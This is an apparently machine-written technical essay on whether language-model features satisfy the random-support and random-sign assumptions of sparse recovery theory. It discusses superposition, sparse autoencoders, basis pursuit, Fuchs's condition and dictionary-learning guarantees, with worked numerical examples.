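# Do language-model features satisfy the random-support and random-sign assumptions of sparse recovery theory?

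## What do the random-support and random-sign assumptions say about a language model?

Sparse recovery is the problem of working out a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. It is studied in a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, borrow its theorems when they split a language model's internal state into separate, meaningful parts. Many of those theorems cover only lists that are typical under two assumptions. The random-support assumption is that the non-zero entries are chosen at random, and the random-sign assumption is that a coin flip decides whether each of those entries is positive or negative. English text does not obviously satisfy these assumptions, and which theorems apply to language models depends on how far it departs from them.

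### The linear model and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of d numbers per token, the activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The theory starts from the assumption that an activation x is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

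x = Dz + noise

The dictionary D has K columns of length one, called atoms. Each atom is the direction of one feature, which represents one property of the text. Examples in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) are that the text is a question, has positive sentiment, is about dogs, or should continue with a number. The code z contains K coefficients, one for each atom. Few properties apply to any one token, so most coefficients should be zero. The support of the code is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients, and S is its size. The noise term is whatever the weighted sum of atoms leaves out.

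This linear picture is itself a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak version, where some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong version, where all of them do. The weak version is well supported, because simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change the model's behaviour in the expected way. There are counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, some models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single atom with a single coefficient cannot represent, although researchers dispute how to interpret that finding.

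If a layer has more features than dimensions (K > d), the atoms cannot all be perpendicular, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. It has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, however, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks use these to represent the extra features, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap between atoms causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in every feature whose atom overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis.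 Its best-known symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise without it, as Barez and colleagues point out.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so x = z₁ − z₂, where each coefficient is either 0 or 1. A decoder that reads a positive x as the first feature and a negative x as the second is correct when at most one feature fires. When both fire, they cancel, and the decoder reports neither. If each feature fires independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs at p = 1%.

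That calculation depends heavily on the two features firing independently. If they always fire together instead, with the same atoms and the same sparsity, they cancel once in 100 inputs, which is every time either feature fires, and the decoder never detects anything.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates the features

Nobody can look up D or z for a trained language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both from a large sample of activations. It is a small network with two steps:

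ẑ = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = D̂ẑ + c

The encoder turns an activation into an estimated code ẑ, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that code. Each entry of ẑ belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D̂ is that latent's guess at an atom. In the ReLU form, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|ẑᵢ|

where the first term measures the rebuilding error and the second, an L1 penalty of strength λ, pushes coefficients towards zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this form on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer. The layer they studied had 512 neurons, and their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. The TopK form drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the others to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active latents directly.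 Values of k from 32 to 150 are common.

In both forms, the researcher also chooses the total number of latents, so that number is not a count of the model's features. A ReLU SAE cannot output negative coefficients, which fits poorly with the random-sign assumption.

### Known and unknown dictionaries

When the dictionary is known, finding the code is the classical compressed sensing problem. There are d equations and more than d unknowns, so infinitely many codes fit the activation, and only requiring the code to be sparse can single one out. A standard method, basis pursuit, considers all the codes that exactly reproduce the activation and chooses the one whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute value.

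In dictionary learning, the researcher has only the activations and must infer both the atoms and the codes. The theoretical question is identifiability, meaning whether the activations determine the dictionary and the codes up to the order, scale and possibly sign of the atoms. Accurate reconstruction does not establish identifiability, since two different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations equally well.

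Interpretability papers have used compressed sensing for both problems, to varying degrees. Elhage and colleagues cite it as one reason to find superposition plausible. Bricken and colleagues describe finding the code as the inner problem of dictionary learning, solvable only because the code is sparse. They still chose the simple SAE over stronger iterative methods, partly because it can handle huge datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the language model itself cannot access. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls compressed sensing the nearest classical analogue of superposition, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits AI safety researchers with importing it, together with dictionary learning, to complete the account.

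Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit appeal to compressed sensing, in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The second step of their three-step argument is a guarantee: recovery succeeds with high probability if d exceeds a constant times S log(K/S). They plot this boundary, without the constant, for the embedding sizes of several real models, including a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters. The inequality assumes a known dictionary, which they concede is unrealistic, and they turn to sparse coding, which estimates the dictionary. They also report a proof that the one-step encoder of an SAE falls short of the best possible recovery. Practice therefore differs from the theorem in both what the researcher knows and the algorithm used, even before considering the statistics of text.

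### Uniform and typical-case guarantees

A uniform guarantee covers every sufficiently sparse code, while a typical-case guarantee covers most codes drawn at random. Even a small dictionary can have the typical-case guarantee without having the uniform one.

Take d = 100 and 100 mutually perpendicular atoms, a₁ to a₁₀₀. Add one more atom, b, nearly parallel to a₁, with a cosine of 0.99 between them:

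b = 0.99a₁ + 0.141a₂

Let every code have S = 2 non-zero coefficients, and suppose that one code uses b with coefficient 1 and a₁ with coefficient −1. The activation is

b − a₁ = −0.01a₁ + 0.141a₂

The right-hand side is also a code with two atoms, so one activation has two equally sparse explanations, and no algorithm can determine which is true. Therefore, no uniform guarantee can hold for this dictionary at S = 2.

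If we choose the support uniformly at random, there are 5,050 possible pairs of the 101 atoms, and only the three pairs drawn from a₁, a₂ and b cause ambiguity. Every other pair yields an activation with exactly one two-atom code, which basis pursuit finds, so recovery works in at least 99.94% of draws.

Whether basis pursuit recovers the true code also depends on the signs of the coefficients. For b − a₁, the true coefficients have a total absolute value of 2, while those of a rival code total 0.15, so basis pursuit returns the wrong code. For b + a₁, the true code still totals 2, but the rival code, 1.99a₁ + 0.141a₂, totals 2.13, so basis pursuit returns the true one.

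The 99.94% figure depends on how the pairs are drawn. Let a₁ stand for Christmas and b for December. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives this pair as an example of features that occur together and can come to occupy similar directions. If so, the pairs of atoms that are hardest to separate are also pairs that text activates together far more often than once in 5,050 draws. Vompa notes that the overlap can reinforce both features and make the usual combination easier to read, and b + a₁ was the harmless case in the example above. The overlap causes problems for unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July".

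Uniform guarantees, which cover every S-sparse code, exist but are hard to verify for a language model's dictionary. In the classical theorem that Garg and colleagues restate, some dictionary with d on the order of S log(K/S) lets basis pursuit recover every S-sparse code exactly. Suitable random matrices have this property, but a language model's dictionary comes from training, so someone would have to check it. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, is easy to compute, but when K is much larger than d, it can certify recovery only up to S of about √d. For d = 4,096 and a million atoms, with all constants set to one, that is around 64 active features, compared with roughly 500 under the S log(K/S) rule. A sharper test uses the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Every S-sparse code is unique if the spark exceeds 2S. But *Enforcing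 Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Typical-case guarantees avoid this problem because they assume less about the dictionary and more about the codes.

The randomness can also be in the atoms instead of the supports and signs. Garg and colleagues prove that if one fixed linear map must read off every S-sparse code, d has to grow almost as S². Vompa shows that d on the order of S log K is enough if the map only has to succeed with high probability for any one fixed support. Vompa's result assumes that the atoms point in independent random directions, which is hard to reconcile with Christmas and December lying close together.

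### The five assumptions

The random-support and random-sign assumptions consist of three separate claims, and two more usually accompany them. At the last word of "The orchestra in Vienna cancelled its Christmas concert last December," the activation might carry features for English text, past events, music, Vienna, Austria, Christmas, December and bad news. These are guesses, since we don't observe the true features. For scale, suppose K = 100,000 and S = 50.

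1. Equal firing rates. Every atom has the same chance, S/K, of being in the support, here one token in 2,000. A feature for English text would presumably fire on nearly every token of an English corpus, and a feature for Vienna on very few.

2. Atoms fire independently of one another. At the rate just given, Christmas and December would share one token in 4 million. Vienna and Austria are further still from independence, because a text about Vienna is nearly always a text about Austria.

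3. Signs are symmetric and independent. Each active coefficient is negative half the time, whatever else is active. A feature for mood might run in both directions, from gloomy to cheerful, but its sign here would depend on the word "cancelled". It is unclear what a negative amount of Vienna would mean.

4. Magnitudes are well behaved. Active coefficients are neither so small that noise and interference hide them nor so large that they drown the rest. Vompa's rule for reading off the support, for instance, needs the smallest active coefficient to exceed the combined error on active and inactive atoms. Christmas may be strong at the word "Christmas" and only a faint trace two words later.

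5. Samples are independent draws. The sentence supplies at least ten activations, and music is probably present in most of them. They carry less information about the dictionary than ten activations from ten unrelated texts.

Assumptions 1 and 2 make up the random-support assumption, and assumption 3 is the random-sign assumption. In the simplest version, where every set of exactly S atoms is equally likely, independence holds only approximately because the number of atoms present is fixed at S. The presence of one atom lowers the chance of another only slightly, from 0.050% to 0.049%.

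Some researchers have already relaxed some of these assumptions. Wang and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with d = 80, K = 100 and S = 5. They dropped assumptions 1 and 3 by drawing supports with very unequal weights, about 250 to 1 between the most and least favoured atoms, and making all coefficients positive. They kept well-behaved magnitudes and independent samples, and no atom tended to occur with any particular other atom. Even so, the atoms of a standard TopK SAE matched the true ones with an average cosine of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the ordered variant that Wang and colleagues propose. So an SAE can evidently fail to find the dictionary even when the data satisfy many of the assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves an identifiability result that requires, among other conditions, that no two concepts always occur together. This condition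 is far weaker than independence, and language might meet it.

### Why the assumptions matter

If an identifiability theorem applies to a language model, and training finds the solution the theorem describes, we have a reason to regard the SAE's latents as the model's own features. Without such a theorem, theory gives us no reason to do so. Shi and colleagues say that either the theorem's assumptions must hold or a further result must show that the theorem tolerates their violation. Barez and colleagues advise treating SAE latents as one workable decomposition among several, which fits the finding that SAEs trained from different random seeds often learn different latents.

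Easily understood latents do not show that an SAE has recovered the model's features. In work that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This matters for monitoring a network for particular features, including ones relevant to safety, as Bricken and colleagues hoped to do. A latent at zero is evidence that a feature is absent if the two coincide, but if the latent is merely a convenient piece of a reconstruction, the feature may still be active.

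## What work do random supports and random signs do in the recovery proofs?

The proofs show most clearly what each assumption contributes when a layer's dictionary D is known and only the code z behind one activation x has to be recovered. We first assume there is no noise, so x = Dz exactly. Of the codes that satisfy this equation, basis pursuit returns the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The proofs must show that this code is the true one.

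### Fuchs's condition

Let I be the support of the true code z, let D_I contain only the active atoms, and suppose that these are linearly independent. A rival code produces the same activation, so it must bring in at least one inactive atom and adjust the active coefficients to compensate. For an inactive atom a_j, the vector

w_j = (D_Iᵀ D_I)⁻¹ D_Iᵀ a_j

contains the S coefficients with which the active atoms best imitate a_j. It works as an exchange rate. Bringing in a_j with a small coefficient t adds |t| to the total absolute value, and it changes the active coefficients by −t·w_j. If sign(z_I) is the list of the S true signs, each +1 or −1, that change saves t(w_j · sign(z_I)). Larger exchanges do no better, because a coefficient that passes through zero starts adding to the total again. Basis pursuit therefore returns z if no exchange can pay for itself:

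|w_j · sign(z_I)| < 1 for every inactive atom j.

*Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by ℓ1 minimization* (Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues, 2011) calls this Fuchs's condition, and statisticians call it the irrepresentable condition. It is sufficient but not necessary for basis pursuit to succeed. A linear combination of the active atoms rarely equals a_j exactly, so a competing solution usually needs several inactive atoms whose components outside the span of the active atoms cancel. Such a combination may not exist even when the condition fails.

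The earlier example with 101 atoms, where b = 0.99a₁ + 0.141a₂, illustrates the condition. When b and a₁ are active, the inactive atom a₂ is a linear combination of them, 7.09b − 7.02a₁, so w = (7.09, −7.02). If the coefficients of b and a₁ in z are both positive, w · sign(z_I) is 0.07 and basis pursuit succeeds. If b's coefficient is positive and a₁'s is negative, the product is 14.1 and basis pursuit fails.

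The condition depends on the signs of the coefficients but not on their magnitudes, so without noise a theorem about basis pursuit needs no assumption about magnitudes. *Beyond Nyquist* (Tropp, Laska and colleagues, 2009), a paper on sampling radio signals, could therefore give every active coefficient a magnitude of one in its simulations.

### The worst case

If the signs can be anything, the worst case is that they match the signs of w_j's entries, so that all S terms add up. The sum is then the ℓ1 norm of w_j, and the condition becomes ‖w_j‖₁ < 1 for every inactive atom. Dossal and colleagues credit this criterion to Joel Tropp.

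Coherence, written μ, gives a bound on that norm. The vector D_Iᵀ a_j has S entries, none larger than μ, so its ℓ1 norm is at most Sμ. The matrix D_Iᵀ D_I has ones on its diagonal and entries of at most μ elsewhere, and multiplying by its inverse enlarges an ℓ1 norm by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (S − 1)μ). Hence

‖w_j‖₁ ≤ Sμ / (1 − (S − 1)μ),

and the right-hand side is below 1 exactly when

S < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

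This is the classical worst-case bound. It holds for every support of that size and every choice of signs.

The bound is also very weak. For K = 4,096 atoms pointing in independent random directions in d = 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, two atoms typically have a cosine of about 0.036, but the largest cosine among the 8.4 million pairs is about 0.19. The bound then covers three active atoms, or two if the coherence reaches 0.2. Arranging the atoms better would not help much, because no dictionary of this shape can have a coherence below 0.033. Even at that value, the bound would cover only 15 active atoms, fewer than the number of latents that TopK autoencoders usually keep active.

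The bound is weak because it assumes that every active atom overlaps with a_j as much as the worst pair in the dictionary does, and that the signs make all these overlaps add up. Random supports make such large overlaps unlikely, and random signs make the overlaps cancel.

### Random supports keep w_j short

The typical-case proofs measure w_j by its ordinary Euclidean length, which is at most the product of two factors:

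‖w_j‖₂ ≤ ‖(D_Iᵀ D_I)⁻¹‖ · ‖D_Iᵀ a_j‖₂

For a matrix, ‖·‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The factor ‖(D_Iᵀ D_I)⁻¹‖ depends on how well conditioned the active atoms are, meaning how far they are from being linearly dependent. If the atoms are perpendicular, D_Iᵀ D_I is the identity matrix and the factor is 1. If D_Iᵀ D_I differs from the identity by at most 1/2 in operator norm, the factor is at most 2.

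The other factor, ‖D_Iᵀ a_j‖₂, is the square root of the sum of squared overlaps between a_j and the active atoms. If every atom has the same chance S/K of being active, its expected square is at most S‖D‖²/K. When the atoms spread evenly over all directions, ‖D‖² = K/d, so the expected square is about S/d. With 20 active atoms in the running example, the factor is then about 0.16, compared with 0.85 if all 20 overlapped with a_j as strongly as the worst pair.

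Conditioning is the harder part. The problem is older than compressed sensing, and *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) traces it back to work by Bourgain and Tzafriri in the 1980s. The result that most recovery proofs use is Tropp's. As Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, restate it, each atom enters the support independently with probability S/K. Then, with q = 2 ln K and provided that S‖D‖²/K ≤ 1/4,

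(E‖D_Iᵀ D_I − Id‖^q)^(1/q) ≤ 30μ ln K + 13√(2S‖D‖² ln K / K)

where Id is the identity matrix and E is the average over random supports. The high power q gives great weight to badly conditioned supports, so a small average implies that they are rare. If the right-hand side is below 1/4, the chance that D_Iᵀ D_I differs from the identity by more than 1/2 is at most K^(−2 ln 2), about 1 in 100,000 for K = 4,096. Candès and Plan add that the theorem also holds, with a slightly larger right-hand side, when exactly S atoms are active.

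Up to constants, the theorem requires the coherence to be at most 1/ln K and S to be at most K/(‖D‖² ln K), which is d/ln K for evenly spread atoms. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) calls the coherence requirement very mild. This requirement does not tighten as S grows, whereas the worst-case bound requires a coherence of at most about 1/(2S).

Because of their constants, these theorems guarantee nothing at the width of a small language model, although they do show how the permitted S grows with d. In the running example, the coherence term alone is about 47, and the proof needs it below 1/4. *Invertibility of random submatrices via tail-decoupling and a Matrix Chernoff Inequality* (Chrétien and Darses, 2011) improved the constant for S about 30-fold and the one for coherence about 60-fold, but its theorem still permits less than one active atom at this size.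 Yet 20 random atoms in 768 dimensions are in fact well conditioned, since D_Iᵀ D_I stretches vectors by factors between roughly 0.70 and 1.35.

This step does not require equal firing rates. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2020) proves a version in which each atom has its own rate, as long as frequently active atoms overlap less with the others.

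Low coherence, however, is essential. Candès and Plan build a dictionary from n/2 pairs of atoms, nearly parallel within each pair and perpendicular between pairs. They draw about 2√n active atoms at random and give them random signs. The recovery method has a very large error when both atoms in some pair are active with opposite signs. Any one pair has only a 2/n chance of this, but for large n the chance that it happens to at least one pair is at least about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A single nearly parallel pair did almost no harm under random supports in the 101-atom example, but a dictionary full of them makes recovery fail most of the time, even though the codes satisfy both assumptions exactly.

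Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, handles such a dictionary with a different random model, which draws supports at random but rejects any that contains two atoms with a cosine above a chosen threshold. The accepted supports are well conditioned with high probability, up to an expected size of order d/log K. Language-model features would fit this model only if those with nearly parallel atoms hardly ever fired together. Vompa's example of Christmas and December, which share a direction because they occur together, suggests otherwise.

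### Random signs make the terms cancel

Once the support is fixed, so is every w_j, and only the signs remain to be drawn. The quantity w_j · sign(z_I) is then a sum of S fixed numbers, each with a random sign in front. If the signs all conspire, the sum reaches ‖w_j‖₁. If they are independent coin flips, most of the terms cancel and its typical size is ‖w_j‖₂, which can be smaller by a factor of up to √S. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the sum strays far beyond its typical size:

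P(|w_j · sign(z_I)| ≥ 1) ≤ 2 exp(−1/(2‖w_j‖₂²))

Fuchs's condition must hold for all K − S inactive atoms at once. The proofs use the union bound, which adds up the atoms' separate chances of failure, so each chance has to be far below 1/K. The exponential bound from Hoeffding's inequality is small enough for this.

That exponential bound requires the signs to be independent of each other. Pairwise uncorrelated signs guarantee only the Chebyshev bound, which is ‖w_j‖₂² for each inactive atom. In the running example with 20 active atoms, this is about 0.027 per inactive atom and sums to over 100 across all of them, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Fair signs are also not enough, because if one coin flip made all S coefficients positive or all negative, each sign would be fair but the signs would not cancel. The signs must also be independent of the support, because otherwise they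 could match the signs of the entries of w_j, which depends on the support.

For random directions, ‖w_j‖₂² averages about S/(d − S). The overlaps contribute S/d, and the rest comes from the active atoms not being quite perpendicular. Putting this average into Hoeffding's inequality for every inactive atom gives a total failure bound of

2(K − S) exp(−(d − S)/(2S)).

For d = 768 and K = 4,096, the values are:

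| Active atoms S | Typical ‖w_j‖₂ | Typical ‖w_j‖₁ | Union bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 3 in 10 trillion |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 4 in 100 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 1.18 | 91 in 100 |

The values in the last column are slightly too low because they are calculated as if every w_j had average length. At S = 20, the squared lengths vary by about a third, and the few longest vectors dominate the sum. Accounting for this raises the Hoeffding bound to roughly 2 in 100.

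The third column shows how far the argument goes without random signs. With about 15 active atoms, ‖w_j‖₁ is below 1 for practically every inactive atom, so a typical support satisfies Fuchs's condition whatever the signs are. Random supports alone raise the limit from 3 atoms to around 15. At S = 30, about one inactive atom in six has ‖w_j‖₁ above 1 and violates Fuchs's condition for some choice of signs. At this width, random signs therefore roughly double the number of active atoms that the proof can handle. The advantage grows with d, because the argument without random signs works only up to an S of order √d, while the full argument works up to an S of order d/ln K.

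### The generic sparse model

Candès and Plan's generic S-sparse model combines the random-sign assumption with the simplest form of the random-support assumption, in which every set of S atoms is equally likely. They assume nothing about the magnitudes. Their theorems are about noisy data, x = Dz + noise, where the noise in each of the d coordinates is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They also replace basis pursuit with the lasso, which minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the code. A ReLU autoencoder's training loss makes the same trade-off.

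Suppose that the coherence is at most A₀/ln K and that S is at most c₀K/(‖D‖² ln K), where A₀ and c₀ are unspecified constants. Then, with a failure probability that shrinks slightly faster than 1/K, the lasso estimate ẑ satisfies

‖Dz − Dẑ‖² ≤ C₀ · 2 ln K · S · σ²

with C₀ = 8(1 + √2)², or about 47. Someone who knew the support in advance would have an expected error of Sσ², so apart from the constant, not knowing it costs a factor of ln K.

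This bounds the reconstruction error. Identifying the right features is a stronger result, and it does depend on the coefficients' magnitudes. If every active coefficient exceeds 8σ√(2 ln K) in magnitude, the lasso also recovers the exact support and all the signs with high probability. For K = 4,096, this threshold is about 33σ. The whole noise vector has a length of about 28σ in 768 dimensions, so to meet this condition, even the weakest active feature would need a coefficient larger than that length. Candès and Plan say that stricter conditions on coherence and sparsity can lower the threshold towards σ√(2 ln K), which is about 4σ here.

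Candès and Plan do not present the random-support, random-sign model as a faithful description of real signals, and neither do Tropp and colleagues, who use the same model with random phases instead of random signs. Candès and Plan note that the large coefficients of images tend to be at low frequencies, and they expect similar results to hold for other models. Tropp and colleagues write that the frequencies and phases of real signals are typically far from random.

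### How loose the bound is

The union bound becomes useless at about 40 active atoms, but basis pursuit keeps working well beyond that. In simulations with random supports and phases, Tropp and colleagues found that it succeeds at least 99% of the time as long as

d ≥ 1.7 S ln(K/S + 1),

which allows about 130 active atoms in the running example. Their matrix had more structure than a set of independent random directions, but they report that the rule resembles the theoretical threshold for Gaussian matrices. The bound therefore gives out at less than a third of the S at which recovery really breaks down.

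Most of the gap comes from Fuchs's condition, not from the inequalities used to check it. In a random dictionary of this size, the condition fails for half of all draws at around S = 51. From there to S = 130, basis pursuit typically succeeds even though the condition fails.

The lasso has no such reserve. Even without noise, it can return the correct support and signs only if |w_j · sign(z_I)| ≤ 1 for every inactive atom j. Dossal and colleagues show that with a Gaussian dictionary, this condition limits the lasso to about d/(2 ln K) active atoms, which is about 46 here. Above that limit, it misses the support of most codes. A ReLU autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty is closer to the lasso than to basis pursuit, so 46 is the more relevant figure for exact support recovery.

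### When the dictionary is random, the signs do not have to be

The running example has a peculiarity: with its random dictionary, the random-sign assumption is unnecessary. Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, fix an arbitrary code first and then draw a Gaussian dictionary. Define

v = D_I (D_Iᵀ D_I)⁻¹ sign(z_I),

so that w_j · sign(z_I) = a_j · v. The vector v depends only on the active atoms and the signs, and the inactive atom a_j is independent of both. Whatever the signs are, a_j · v follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of about S/(d − S). The inner products between atoms already have random signs, and multiplying them by the signs of the code changes nothing. An all-positive code is as easy to recover as any other, and by the same argument one support is as good as another.

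The resulting theorem requires d to exceed 2S ln K + S by some margin, so S can be at most about 43 in the running example. Because this calculation averages over the dictionary, the varying lengths of the w_j no longer matter, and the failure figures in the table become upper bounds.

The guarantee is for one code chosen before the dictionary. If the dictionary is chosen first, someone could search for a code that can't be recovered with it. Suitable random dictionaries have the uniform guarantee, which rules out such codes, but proving this may require more dimensions. For their more structured matrix, Tropp and colleagues prove recovery of one random signal when d is of order S ln K + ln³ K. Their guarantee for all signals needs d of order S ln⁶ K, though they suspect the ln⁶ K factor can be reduced to ln² K.

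Training on text shapes the atoms of a language model's dictionary, and the same kind of text determines which features fire together and with which signs, so the dictionary is not drawn independently of its codes. The argument of Candès and Recht therefore does not automatically apply, and a proof for a fixed dictionary must rely on randomness in the codes.

### When the dictionary is fixed

A small constructed example shows how much the signs can matter. It has 25 mutually perpendicular active atoms and 3 inactive ones. Each inactive atom has a cosine of 0.1 with every active atom. The rest of each inactive atom lies in a plane perpendicular to all the active atoms, where the three remainders point 120° apart and sum to zero. The largest absolute cosine between any two of the 28 atoms is 0.125, so the coherence is lower than in the random dictionary.

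For each of the three inactive atoms, every entry of w_j is 0.1. If all 25 active coefficients are positive, w_j · sign(z_I) = 2.5. Giving each inactive atom a coefficient t then adds 3t to the ℓ1 norm but lowers the sum of the active coefficients by 7.5t, so basis pursuit always returns the wrong code, whatever the magnitudes. With independent random signs, it fails only if at least 18 of the 25 signs agree, which happens in 4.3% of draws. Restricting the search to non-negative codes relaxes Fuchs's condition to w_j · sign(z_I) < 1, but 2.5 still violates it.

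Regular structure in the support can be just as damaging. Candès and Plan take signals of length 256 and a dictionary of 256 single spikes and 255 sinusoids, with a coherence of only 0.09. A constant signal can be written as a combination of 24 atoms, 16 of them evenly spaced spikes and 8 of them matching sinusoids. If the constant is 1, the absolute values of those coefficients add up to about 430. Using all 256 spikes, each with coefficient 1, gives a total of only 256, so minimising the ℓ1 norm favours the code with over ten times as many atoms. In their numerical test with noise, the lasso selected 256 atoms. The example does not contradict their theorems, because a uniformly random support would almost never be spaced so evenly.

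Candès and Plan also state their result without any probability over codes. A pattern is a choice of S atoms and a sign for each, and the lasso's error bound holds for codes with any pattern outside a bad fraction of at most O(1/K). In this form, the random assumptions mean only that all patterns count equally. With K = 4,096 and S = 20, there are about 7 × 10⁵⁹ patterns. If 6 in 100,000 of them are bad, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁵ bad patterns, so all 8 billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders could have bad patterns without contradicting the theorem.

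At S = 20, only one sign pattern in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, is all positive. A theorem that allows failure on 6 sign patterns in 100,000 could therefore fail on every all-positive code.

Some algorithms need random supports but not random signs. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds up the support one atom at a time, choosing the atom that has the largest inner product with the unexplained part of the activation. Ruetz and Schnass prove that it succeeds with high probability under random supports and arbitrary signs if each coefficient is a fixed fraction of the next larger one. The largest remaining coefficient then exceeds the combined interference from all the smaller ones, even when their contributions all have the same sign. If the S coefficients are equal, none is larger than the rest, and the theorem's condition again limits S to the order of √d.

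## What do theorems about learning an unknown dictionary assume about the codes?

With a known dictionary, each activation poses a separate problem. With an unknown one, many activations have to determine the dictionary together. If N activations form the columns of a matrix X and their codes form the columns of Z, the task is to find both factors of

X = DZ.

Theorems about learning an unknown dictionary need assumptions about how the codes are distributed, as well as how sparse each one is. Replacing the dictionary D with DM⁻¹ and the codes Z with MZ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible K × K matrix M, so sparsity must rule out every M except those that only reorder, rescale or flip the atoms. A single activation can't do this, however sparse its code is, because a dictionary with an atom in that activation's direction represents it with one coefficient. Other dictionaries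 can be ruled out only when the same K atoms must sparsely represent many activations, and the number of activations needed depends on which combinations of atoms they contain.

A dictionary can't be learned unless every atom fires at least once in the sample. If all atoms fire at rate S/K, this takes about (K/S) ln K activations, or 23,000 for K = 100,000 and S = 50. The known guarantees that didn't assume random codes needed far more data. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) cites earlier work that required S + 1 activations from every possible support, or about 3 × 10⁴⁰ activations for K = 768 and S = 20. The paper proves that on the order of K ln K activations are enough if the codes are random and the dictionary is square (K = d). For K = 768, that is about 5,000, ignoring the constant factor.

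### The Bernoulli-Gaussian model

The standard random model draws each coefficient as a product:

z_k = ξ_k g_k

The switch ξ_k is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and g_k follows a standard Gaussian distribution. All the switches and Gaussian values are independent across atoms and activations. A code has pK non-zero coefficients on average. With K = 768 and an average of 20, about 70% of codes have between 16 and 24.

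The assumptions of equal firing rates, independent firing, symmetric signs and independent samples therefore hold exactly. The magnitudes fit the theorems' assumptions less well, because 8% of the active coefficients lie within 0.1 of zero.

In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) chose Gaussian values for the nonzero entries mainly to keep the proofs simple, and they expect the same results for many other distributions. They did not use a Laplace distribution, the natural match for the ℓ1 norm, because it never produces an exact zero.

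### The true dictionary as a local minimum

Gribonval and Schnass minimize the total ℓ1 norm of the codes over all pairs of a dictionary with unit-length atoms and a code matrix that together reproduce X exactly. This problem is not convex, and each solution has 2^K · K! equivalent versions, obtained by reordering the K atoms and flipping their signs. They therefore ask only whether the true pair is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to the dictionary lowers the total norm.

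Two atoms with cosine c are enough to see how the codes enter. Tilt a₁ by a small amount ε towards a₂ (or away from it, if ε is negative). To keep the activation the same, the coefficient of a₁ must become (1 + εc)z₁ and that of a₂ must become z₂ − εz₁. If a₁ fires alone, a₂ now needs a coefficient it did not need before, which adds |εz₁| to the ℓ1 norm. If both fire, the coefficient of a₂ grows or shrinks depending on the signs. With m for the average magnitude of an active coefficient, the average change is, to first order,

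pm(εc + |ε|(1 − p)) − εp² E[z₁ sign(z₂)],

where the expectation E is over activations in which both atoms fire. Independent random signs make this expectation zero. The change is then positive for every small tilt exactly when |c| < 1 − p, so sparser codes permit more overlap between the atoms.

If all coefficients are positive, the expectation is m, and the condition becomes |c − p| < 1 − p, or 2p − 1 < c < 1. For sparse codes, this still allows almost any angle between the two atoms. Positive codes therefore shift the condition but don't eliminate the local minimum, at least when the two atoms are active independently.

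For K atoms, the theorem replaces |c| with μ₂. To compute it, take one atom, add up its squared cosines with all the others, take the square root, and use the largest result over all atoms. The condition is

μ₂ < 1 − p − √(πK/2N),

and for a fixed p, the number of activations needed is of order K ln K. This is a strict requirement on the dictionary. For 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ₂ is slightly above 1, so the theorem does not cover them at any p. The theorem also does not rule out false local minima elsewhere, although for sparse codes these were rare in the authors' two-atom experiments.

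### Uniqueness for square dictionaries

Spielman and colleagues prove a global result that keeps the independent switches but allows any symmetric distribution with light tails in place of the Gaussian. Each row of Z lists one atom's coefficients across all activations. When the dictionary is square and invertible, every row of Z is a linear combination of the rows of X, and they show that the rows of Z are the sparsest such combinations.

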